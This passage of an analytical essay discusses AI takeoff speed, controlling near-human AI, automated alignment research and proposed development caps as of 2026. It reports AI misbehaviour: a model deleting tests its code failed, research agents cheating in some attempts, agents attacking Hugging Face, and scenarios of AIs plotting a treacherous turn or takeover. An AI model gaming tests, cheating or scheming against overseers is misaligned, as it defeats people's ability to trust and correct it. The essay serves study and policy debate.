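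Developers can also stop capability research for a while. If 1,000 researchers spent a year only on safety, with AI making them ten times as fast, they would do 10,000 researcher-years of safety work. The same halt before AI could help would produce only 1,000. A halt is therefore most valuable once AI is very useful, which is when a company has the most to gain by continuing. Control matters during such a halt because people must be able to use the AI safely for the whole year.

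### The exchange over *The Problem*

In 2025 MIRI's essay *The Problem* started a long online discussion about whether several years with near-human AI would make a difference. The essay argues that AI is unlikely to stay near human level for long. In Go, for example, within a year AI went from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the best.

Greenblatt objected to the claim that AI vastly outperforms people as soon as it can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards. A participant who agreed with the essay's main point conceded that this was hyperbole. That participant estimated that Go programs took about eight years to go from playing at all to playing far better than any human, and that chess programs took about forty.

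Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought transhuman AI would arrive in a very different world if AIs about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and other remote work existed for several years before anything far better. By then, everyone would have seen how important AI is, and researchers would have used the human-level systems for safety research and studied when they turn against people. Researchers might also be able to give these systems tasks they wouldn't trust a superintelligence to do. Shlegeris still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 percent.

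Another participant asked whether a three-year window would change the conclusion. Someone replied that it would make a takeover about three times less likely. A participant who had worked on the essay thought people who hope to use the window are too confident about what it will look like. Those people have many ideas for how things could go well, but this participant expected the ideas to fail together, so having many adds less safety than it seems to.

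Yudkowsky denied that gradual progress removes the problem of the first critical try. He compared AI to a dragon that people raise in a city. Whether it takes a day or a decade to grow up, people will at some point have to rely on what they learned from a dragon too small to burn the city down. Raising a hundred dragons that grow at different speeds doesn't help, because together they still become strong enough to destroy the city.

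Shlegeris agreed that some risk always remains, but he wanted a reason to think that lessons from weaker AI will probably fail on stronger AI, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. He distinguished the level of ability at which AIs start plotting against people from the level at which they could win. If they start plotting long before they could win, people can study the plots and test remedies while failure is still survivable. If they start only long after they could win, people will for a while have helpers that are more capable than themselves and are not plotting. The plan is riskiest if AIs reach both levels at nearly the same time.

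The speed of takeoff matters most to this part of the dispute. Shlegeris noted that very fast progress makes AIs much more likely to reach the two levels close together in time. A gap in ability that takes three years to cross in a soft takeoff might take three weeks in a hard one, leaving people hardly any time to learn from the plots or use the helpers.

Yudkowsky replied that many things will change between the two stages. He imagined two dozen changes, of which people notice twelve early, foresee six and miss six. If the six missed changes break a third of their solutions, he argued, everyone dies. Another participant objected that safeguards can back each other up, so the remaining two thirds may be plenty.

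Which of them is right depends on how many of the safeguards must work and whether they fail independently. Suppose there are six, and each has an independent two-thirds chance of working. If all six must work, the chance of success is about 9 percent. If any one is enough, it is 99.9 percent. The second figure is too optimistic if a capable AI can look for one plan that gets past all six, because the failures would no longer be independent.

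Yudkowsky also doubted that companies would do the careful work Shlegeris described. He pointed out that one of Anthropic's models was already deleting tests that its code failed, and that nobody had paused development to fix this first. Shlegeris agreed that companies would probably be wildly more reckless than in his example, and disputed only the claim that learning from weaker systems is impossible. He has the better argument on that point, but OpenAI's failure to act on the early warnings in 2026 supports Yudkowsky's view of how companies behave.

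They also seemed to disagree about much longer windows. Shlegeris believed Yudkowsky thought humanity would lose even if it paused for ten years and used human-level AI for alignment research throughout. Another participant thought Yudkowsky would see noticeably better odds in that case, but would expect companies to neglect a kind of "technical philosophy" that alignment requires. Someone else called a thousand years of careful research a natural investment, given the stakes. If alignment depends on philosophical work that people can only partly hand over to AI, even a large speed-up would do little to make up for having fewer years.

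### Automated alignment researchers

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme tested how much alignment research AI can do. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces known safety failures with little human help. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also reported that agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Because AI was already helping to build its successors, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether it could also speed up alignment research.

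*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each kind, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they had learned before trying again.

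Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, improving from 60 to 80 out of 100 closes half the gap. They combined three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

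| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96 percent |
| Deception | States something it privately represents as false when under pressure | 82 percent |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79 percent |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67 percent |
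| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes | 60 percent |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57 percent |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41 percent |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40 percent |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39 percent |
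| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26 percent |

For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. Methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations. But when the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over.

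For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and were paid $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

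The comparison favours the agents in two ways. They could see their scores and try again, while the human researchers submitted their ideas without testing them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to score well by chance. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50, and random error typically moved a score by about 5 points, the best would score about 63. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the tests, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

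The agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the human ideas closed 20 percent of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods closed 85 percent. But Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human idea. A laboratory that could pick out its researchers' best idea in advance would gain much less from the agents than the comparison with the average idea suggests.

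Another experiment comes closer to the cycle the plan requires. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best method, which used only about 2,400 training examples, had closed 65 percent of the gap. The version of Opus that Anthropic released had closed 72 percent.

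Sonnet was only two points below the early Opus on Epoch's index, a gap of about seven weeks at the recent rate of progress. Sonnet had also optimised for the same kind of simulated audit that measured its success. The experiment therefore shows that a slightly weaker model can improve a stronger one's measured behaviour, but not that the method would work across a large gap. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

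### Problems without a test

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems where an objective score could measure whether each of these methods worked. They warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to judge. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automating such research can be dangerous because people may not notice the AI's mistakes.

Some problems that nobody can measure now may become measurable. Chen and colleagues suggest that, from a few examples of a new failure, an agent could build a test that reliably triggers it. But somebody has to notice the failure first. If a model does something terrible in one in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1 percent chance of showing it.

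Other failures may appear only when an AI works by itself for days. Five agents could try about 150 methods in two days because each method needed only half an hour of training. If each attempt needed a three-day trial, the same five agents, each running one trial at a time, would need 90 days for 150 attempts, which is an entire three-month window. With more computers, each agent could run several trials at once. But Chen and colleagues worry that safety could still improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

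The hardest case is still the treacherous turn, because training against the tests could make an AI better at passing them without changing what it would do once it had real power. The AI doing the research may also cheat. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, though never in a method they reported as a success. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of the cheating, because Claude's written reasoning usually revealed it, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

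Success at fixing measurable failures is therefore good evidence that AI can do a lot of useful safety work, and it leaves people more time for problems that have no test. It is much weaker evidence that people could recognise a correct solution to one of those problems, because that ability may not improve at all as AI gets better at fixing measurable failures.

### How long a window the plan needs

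How long the plan takes depends on how many rounds are needed to reach transhuman AI and how long each one takes. If there are five rounds, and people need six months to check the research, train the next system and test it, the plan takes two and a half years. If AI did most of the checking and each round took two weeks, the plan would take ten weeks. But people would then be relying on AI to judge whether AI is safe, and that is the judgement where a mistake would do the most harm.

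One participant in the exchange over *The Problem* thought people could plausibly have more than six months to a year with AI that was very helpful for safety research. The participant gave a 60 percent chance that AIs would not start scheming until somewhat after they outperformed top experts at nearly everything, and about a 35 percent chance that this would happen and people would also have time to hand over alignment research successfully.

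The essay *My AI Opinions* gives odds for a longer period, from AGI to an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it had its own laboratories and factories. It gives a 25 percent chance that this takes less than two years, a 50 percent chance that it takes less than ten, and a 75 percent chance that it takes less than fifty. By these odds, a plan that needs two and a half years would probably have enough time. But AI might be able to overpower people long before it could advance technology that fast.

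A takeoff of two or three years counts as hard under Sotala and Yampolskiy's definition, but it could allow several careful rounds. A three-month takeoff would allow one round at most, unless people skipped much of the checking. In the takeoff of weeks or hours that Yudkowsky described in 2001, people might not finish checking even one important result.

Even such a fast takeoff would not refute the plan outright, because AI can start helping with safety research before it reaches human level. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested were already helping with it in 2026, when AI still could not do all of a researcher's job. If progress stayed slow until human level and only then became very fast, people could have years of AI help before the takeoff. But they could not test their methods in advance on the systems that appear during the takeoff, so they would have to get those methods right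 using only weaker AIs, or stop at human level until they had done more work.

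## How views on takeoff speed bear on restricting development

The last way controlling a human-level AI could help is if development is capped. Every developer would then stop at or below an agreed level, so premise 3 of the critics' argument would be false. Whether people want a cap, and where they would set it, often depends on how fast they expect AI to improve without one.

### Two defences in a fault tree

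*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree to show how an AI could improve itself until it is transhuman and then take control from people. Engineers use fault trees to work out how a nuclear power station could fail. The accident goes at the top, and the events that could combine to cause it go below. An AND means all the events below it must happen, and an OR means one is enough.

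In their tree, a catastrophe happens only if six conditions hold. It must be possible for AI to become transhuman this way, somebody must build the AI that starts the process, and containment must fail. People must also fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from doing harm.

Barrett and Baum use "containment" unusually broadly, to cover both limits on takeoff, which keep an AI from becoming transhuman, and barriers around an AI that has become transhuman anyway. They write in one sentence that containment fails if either defence fails, but in the next that the AI must both take off and get past the barriers. Only the second version makes sense, because a barrier that holds is enough to contain the AI even after a takeoff.

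The paper gives no probabilities, but invented ones show how the tree works. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the limits on takeoff fail, and a 90 percent chance that the barriers fail if the limits do. The chance that both fail is then 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percent. Without any limits on takeoff, only the barriers would have to fail, and the chance of that would be 90 percent.

The chance of a catastrophe is lower, because the other conditions must also hold. If somebody is certain to build such an AI, and there is a 50 percent chance that its goals are unsafe and nothing deters it, the risk is 13.5 percent.

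Improving one defence helps more when the other is weak. If better limits failed 20 percent of the time instead of 30, the chance that both defences fail would drop from 27 to 18 percent. If better barriers failed 80 percent of the time instead of 90, it would drop only to 24 percent. Anyone who accepts premise 4, that the methods for holding a human-level AI will not hold a transhuman one, therefore has a strong reason to work on limits.

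A faster takeoff could weaken both defences, since people would have less time to notice that an AI had passed a limit and to test the barriers. If the chances of failure rose to 60 and 95 percent, both would fail at once 57 percent of the time. One way to give an AI safe goals is to guide it as it grows, much as parents guide a child, but Barrett and Baum point out that this works only in a soft takeoff. If losing this option also raised the chance of unsafe goals from 50 to 80 percent, the risk of catastrophe would rise from 13.5 to about 46 percent.

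A limit on development can work however fast a takeoff would be, provided it stops development before self-improvement begins.

### Where a limit has to bind

A limit must leave room for two kinds of error. People can't say exactly where AI becomes dangerous, partly because human level is so vague, and AI will keep improving while they find out that it has reached the limit and make developers stop. The margin they need is roughly

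margin = uncertainty about the dangerous level + pace of progress × response time

If AI became dangerous at a score between 190 and 210 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a government needed six months to react, the limit on development should be below 190 by as much as AI would improve in those six months. At 15 points a year, AI would gain 7.5 points, so the limit should be about 182. At ten times that pace, it would gain 75 points, so the limit should be 115. GPT-5 had already scored 150 in August 2025, so it would be too late to set the lower limit.

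A shorter response time makes a big difference. If the required stop were automatic and developers could complete it within a week, the limit could be 187 even at the faster pace. People who expect a hard takeoff therefore have reason to want either limits that take effect well in advance or automatic stops.

In a soft takeoff, governments can adjust the rules as they see how AI develops. They can require tests, tighten the rules after an incident and relax them if the danger turns out to be smaller than they feared. They regulate aircraft and medicines this way. This approach also avoids giving up the benefits of AI because of a danger that might never appear.

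If people prepare for a hard takeoff and get a soft one, they lose some years of AI's benefits, which could include medical treatments that would have saved lives, but if they prepare for a soft takeoff and get a hard one, they may have no chance to correct the mistake. Early limits on development can therefore be reasonable even for somebody who thinks a hard takeoff is unlikely. How likely it must be to justify those limits depends on how much good the delayed AI would have done.

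### Limiting computation

Governments can't inspect intelligence directly, so some proposals limit the computing power behind it. Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computation used to train models and to run them. The cap on running them would limit how fast an AI can work. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, and they could build in security features like those in phones.

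Barrett and Baum list three routes to a takeoff: more hardware, faster hardware and better software. A cap on computation deals well with the first two but is weak against the third, because better software gets more out of the same computers. If a government set the cap at a hundredth of the dangerous level, software that became three times as efficient each year would use up this margin in just over four years. If it became ten times as efficient each year, the margin would last two years. If efficiency doubled every eleven days, about the starting pace that Davidson and Houlden calculated for fully automated research, the margin would last about ten weeks.

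A government could lower the cap as software improved, but it could hardly do so every few weeks. The cap would also make the fastest of these rates much less likely, because the eleven-day figure assumes a huge number of artificial researchers, which also need computers. A cap on computation therefore works best if it takes effect before AI does most of the research.

A halt in development carries its own risk because it could make the eventual takeoff faster. Barrett and Baum cite earlier work suggesting that an AI built sooner would take off more slowly because its hardware and programming tools would be poorer. If the number of AI chips kept growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, there would be 36 times as many after a three-year halt, and whoever restarted first could use them at once. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, but a halt that covers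 only training would still allow chips to accumulate. Aguirre's proposal partly avoids this problem by limiting the use of the chips too.

### One careful developer is not enough

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argued that even if all the leading developers held back together, they would only delay the danger, because developers with less computing power would eventually be able to build the same systems.

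Barrett and Baum raise a similar problem with review boards that would stop risky projects. One country's board may lack authority over projects in another, and it could miss a secret project in its own country. They also consider having one AI prevent others from gaining power. That AI would have to be strong enough to overrule every rival, so it would probably exceed the cap it was supposed to enforce.

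A soft takeoff makes the number of developers a bigger problem, because competitors have years to catch up and AI spreads through the economy. If each developer has a 98 percent chance of staying below the cap in a given year, the chance that all of them do is 94 percent with three developers and 45 percent with forty. By the time there are forty, many businesses may also depend on AI and resist any limit on it.

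On the other hand, a breach does less damage when takeoff is soft. An inspector who finds a forbidden project after six months may still be able to close it before its AI becomes transhuman. In a hard takeoff there might be only three developers to watch, but a single breach could produce a transhuman AI before anyone can stop it. Perfect compliance is therefore harder to get in a soft takeoff, but less necessary.

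A cap also has to last. If somebody had a 2 percent chance of getting around it each year, it would have about a 50 percent chance of holding for 35 years. This is a reason to treat a cap as a way to gain time for research, unless its supporters can make it very hard to evade.

### Proposals for a cap

Aguirre proposes legal liability as well as limits on chips. A company that built a system with high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence would be strictly liable for the harm the system caused, so it would have to pay even if it had not been careless. Companies that built more limited systems would get some protection from strict liability. He wants developers to build "Tool AI", which can be very capable but does not combine all three traits.

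Aguirre expects automated research to lead to runaway AI progress and thinks this may already have begun, but some of his reasons for a cap don't depend on takeoff speed. He expects even AI that stays under control to concentrate power in a few companies and put many people out of work, and he thinks competition between countries could lead to war. He leaves open whether people might build more powerful systems later, after they have learned to do so safely and decided on it together.

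MIRI wants an international halt to development that could lead to superintelligence, with governments monitoring the chips it would require. The halt is urgent if, as MIRI expects, AI stays near human level only briefly, but MIRI's argument about the first critical try would support a halt even in a soft takeoff.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a legal cap in September 2026. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of its general ability. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violators could face up to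 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Because the definition includes AI that only matches people, the cap would be at human level, or slightly below it given the wording about easy modification. But "a broad range" could already describe the best models of 2026, and the bill would have the agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* observed that regulators would have to decide when improvement over enough abilities becomes unacceptable. The disempowerment part is closer to what makes an AI dangerous, but it might be much harder for an agency to test.

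On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of cap, based on common limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quoted Altman's summary that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people".

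One way to restrict development would be to limit the gap between AI and human capabilities instead of capping AI at a fixed level. Altman and Brockman argue that even an aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond what people can understand. That concern has little to do with how fast the gap opens.

They would measure ability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower number is better. For a text of N words (or parts of words),

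perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next.

Perplexity is easy to compute but a poor measure of how far an AI has surpassed people. Language models have long been better than people at predicting the next word, so a limit set at the human score would forbid models that nobody considers dangerous. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning may explain much of the faster progress since 2024. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code.

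OpenAI also wants other tests, and its first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does. That is a better basis for a limit because it concerns control directly. InfoCom noted that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

### Slowing, deterring and restricting access

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow development without stopping it. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He published a second part on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it proposed a law letting the government block unsafe models, along with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Developers might have to wait 60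 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

The waiting period would have the most effect in a fast takeoff. If a company needed a year to produce each new model, a 90-day wait would make the cycle 25 percent longer. If AI had shortened the work to ten days, the same wait would make the cycle ten times as long and allow no more than about four new generations a year. The rule would limit how often AI can help build a better AI, but not how much better each one may be, so a few very large steps could still be dangerous.

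Amodei believes that AI self-improvement is beginning and that people can still make it safe if they have more time. He said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Common Dreams quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. Casar replied that people must ban AI too powerful for them to control. They disagree more about whether people can learn to control the AI that comes next than about how fast AI is improving.

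Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that fear of this could keep every country from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat applies to any project that rivals consider too dangerous, rather than to all AI above a fixed level.

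Deterrence works only if takeoff is neither very slow nor very fast. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that automated research could produce a decade of progress in a year, which would give rivals a reason to intervene. But if the same progress took a weekend, a rival might discover the project only after it had succeeded. Countries that expected this would want to strike earlier, perhaps at an ordinary data centre, so the faster they expected takeoff to be, the less stable deterrence would become.

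In November, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. This is another objection to a large gap in capability, and it would hold at any takeoff speed.

Luuk argues that governments should restrict what AI systems are allowed to do and know, instead of limiting only their intelligence. In his simulations, some steps required permission, which took the same time for every agent. In the digital setting, a very intelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one without these steps, but 2.8 times as fast with them. For example, if one AI needs a day for a task and another needs nine, the first is nine times as fast. If both must also wait three days for a permit, they need four days and twelve, so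 the first is only three times as fast.

Such delays help only if the AI can't avoid them, and Luuk accepts that an intelligent system with enough knowledge and access could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure. His argument is also weaker for digital work, which includes most AI research. So if a hard takeoff in software is likely, restrictions on access don't remove the reason for a cap.

### Opponents of limits

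Opponents of restriction expect very different futures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades. They want governments to make society more resilient. They doubt that efforts to keep powerful AI from most people would work, and think such efforts would concentrate power in the few companies allowed to build it. If AI spreads slowly, people will have time to repair most of the damage it causes.

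The Trump administration puts American leadership first. VOA quoted President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that people must watch it carefully. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

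Neither of them gave a takeoff speed, but a hard takeoff can make their argument stronger. A six-month lead may not matter much when progress is slow. But if AI went from human level to transhuman in three months, the country with that lead would have a transhuman AI before its rival had a human-level one. So someone who trusts one country and fears the other could oppose limits because they expect a hard takeoff.

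### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This follows from the problem Yudkowsky described, since a company that stops alone may only give the lead to another.

The companies nevertheless paused some of their work. OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models altogether after a research model got limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, with internet access barred. This second pause lasted 11 days, according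 to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, InfoCom reported.

At 15 points a year on Epoch's index, AI gains less than half a point in 11 days and under two points in six weeks. These pauses gave people time to fix particular faults, but they hardly changed when AI will reach any given level. In a takeoff where software efficiency doubled every 11 days, it would double almost four times in six weeks. The same pause would then be far more valuable, but the company would also lose far more of its lead.

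On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Better controls might reveal that a company should stop, but the accord doesn't oblige it to.

The United States and China agreed that month to hold talks on the technology. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the first meeting was due by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that in his remarks on 10 November he did not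 say whether the channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement would restrict one use of AI, however capable the AI became. A working channel for reporting incidents could matter more for a cap, because countries that can't tell each other about an accident are unlikely to agree on limits that need inspection.

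On 16 November the US Commerce Department also tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The restrictions may slow AI in China, but they are meant to preserve the American lead, so they don't limit what American companies build.

| Measure | Status at the start of December 2026 | Effect on how capable AI may become |
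|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's change of pause policy | In force | Neither caps nor slows; removes a reason to stop |
| Training pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI's ended; Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks | Slow it briefly |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Neither |
| US–China dialogue | Agreed, early stage | Neither |
| US chip restrictions | In force | Slow it in China |
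| Amodei's outline for a law | Proposal | Slows it, and could block individual models |
| OpenAI's common limits | Proposal without enforcement | A cap that can rise |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Not law | A permanent cap near human level |

Every measure that would set a cap was still a proposal. When Sanders and Casar presented their bill, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of leading AI companies supported it. The November elections improved its prospects. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* described the incoming Democratic majority as eager to slow AI, but moderates' support for the bill as uncertain. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, but Trump could veto it.

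### How much depends on speed

Beliefs about takeoff speed do not reliably predict positions on restricting development. MIRI's argument for a halt and OpenAI's argument for limits on the gap would still hold if takeoff were slow. Believers in what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine expect a fast takeoff and want their own side to win it. People who agree on the speed can still disagree about limits because they disagree about whether a careful developer could control a transhuman AI.

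An example with invented numbers shows how much this second question matters. Suppose a country's careful developers can either continue or stop. If they stop, others may stop too or may carry on without them. The table gives the risk of catastrophe in each case, and its last column shows how likely the others must be to stop too for the careful developers to lower the total risk by stopping.

| Belief | Careful developers continue | They stop, others carry on | Everybody stops | Chance of others stopping needed |
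|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff, nobody could keep control | 57% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Hard takeoff, careful developers could | 10% | 60% | 5% | 91% |
| Soft takeoff, nobody could keep control | 27% | 30% | 5% | 12% |
| Soft takeoff, careful developers could | 8% | 30% | 5% | 88% |

The last column is the difference between the second and first risks, divided by the difference between the second and third. In the first row, for example, it is (60 − 57)/(60 − 5), or about 5 percent. The answer changes by only a few percentage points with the speed of takeoff, but by more than 75 with the belief about control. Speed would matter more with other numbers, especially if a careful developer could keep control in a soft takeoff but not in a hard one. The example also leaves out the benefits of AI, which would make people less willing to stop when the risk is low.

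That exception matters because many people think control depends on speed. Shlegeris expects people to learn much more from human-level AI if they have several years with it, and Amodei wants to slow development so that safety research can keep up. For them, a slower takeoff makes it safer to continue, so slowing AI down is a way to reduce the risk. For someone who thinks the methods will fail across a large gap however long people prepare, extra time helps only if people use it to find a different solution or decide to stop.

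Expected takeoff speed has a clearer effect on when and how governments limit development. A government that expects a soft takeoff can wait for better tests and base its rules on the results, while one that expects a hard takeoff must decide before it has the evidence it most wants, and must persuade other countries to do the same.
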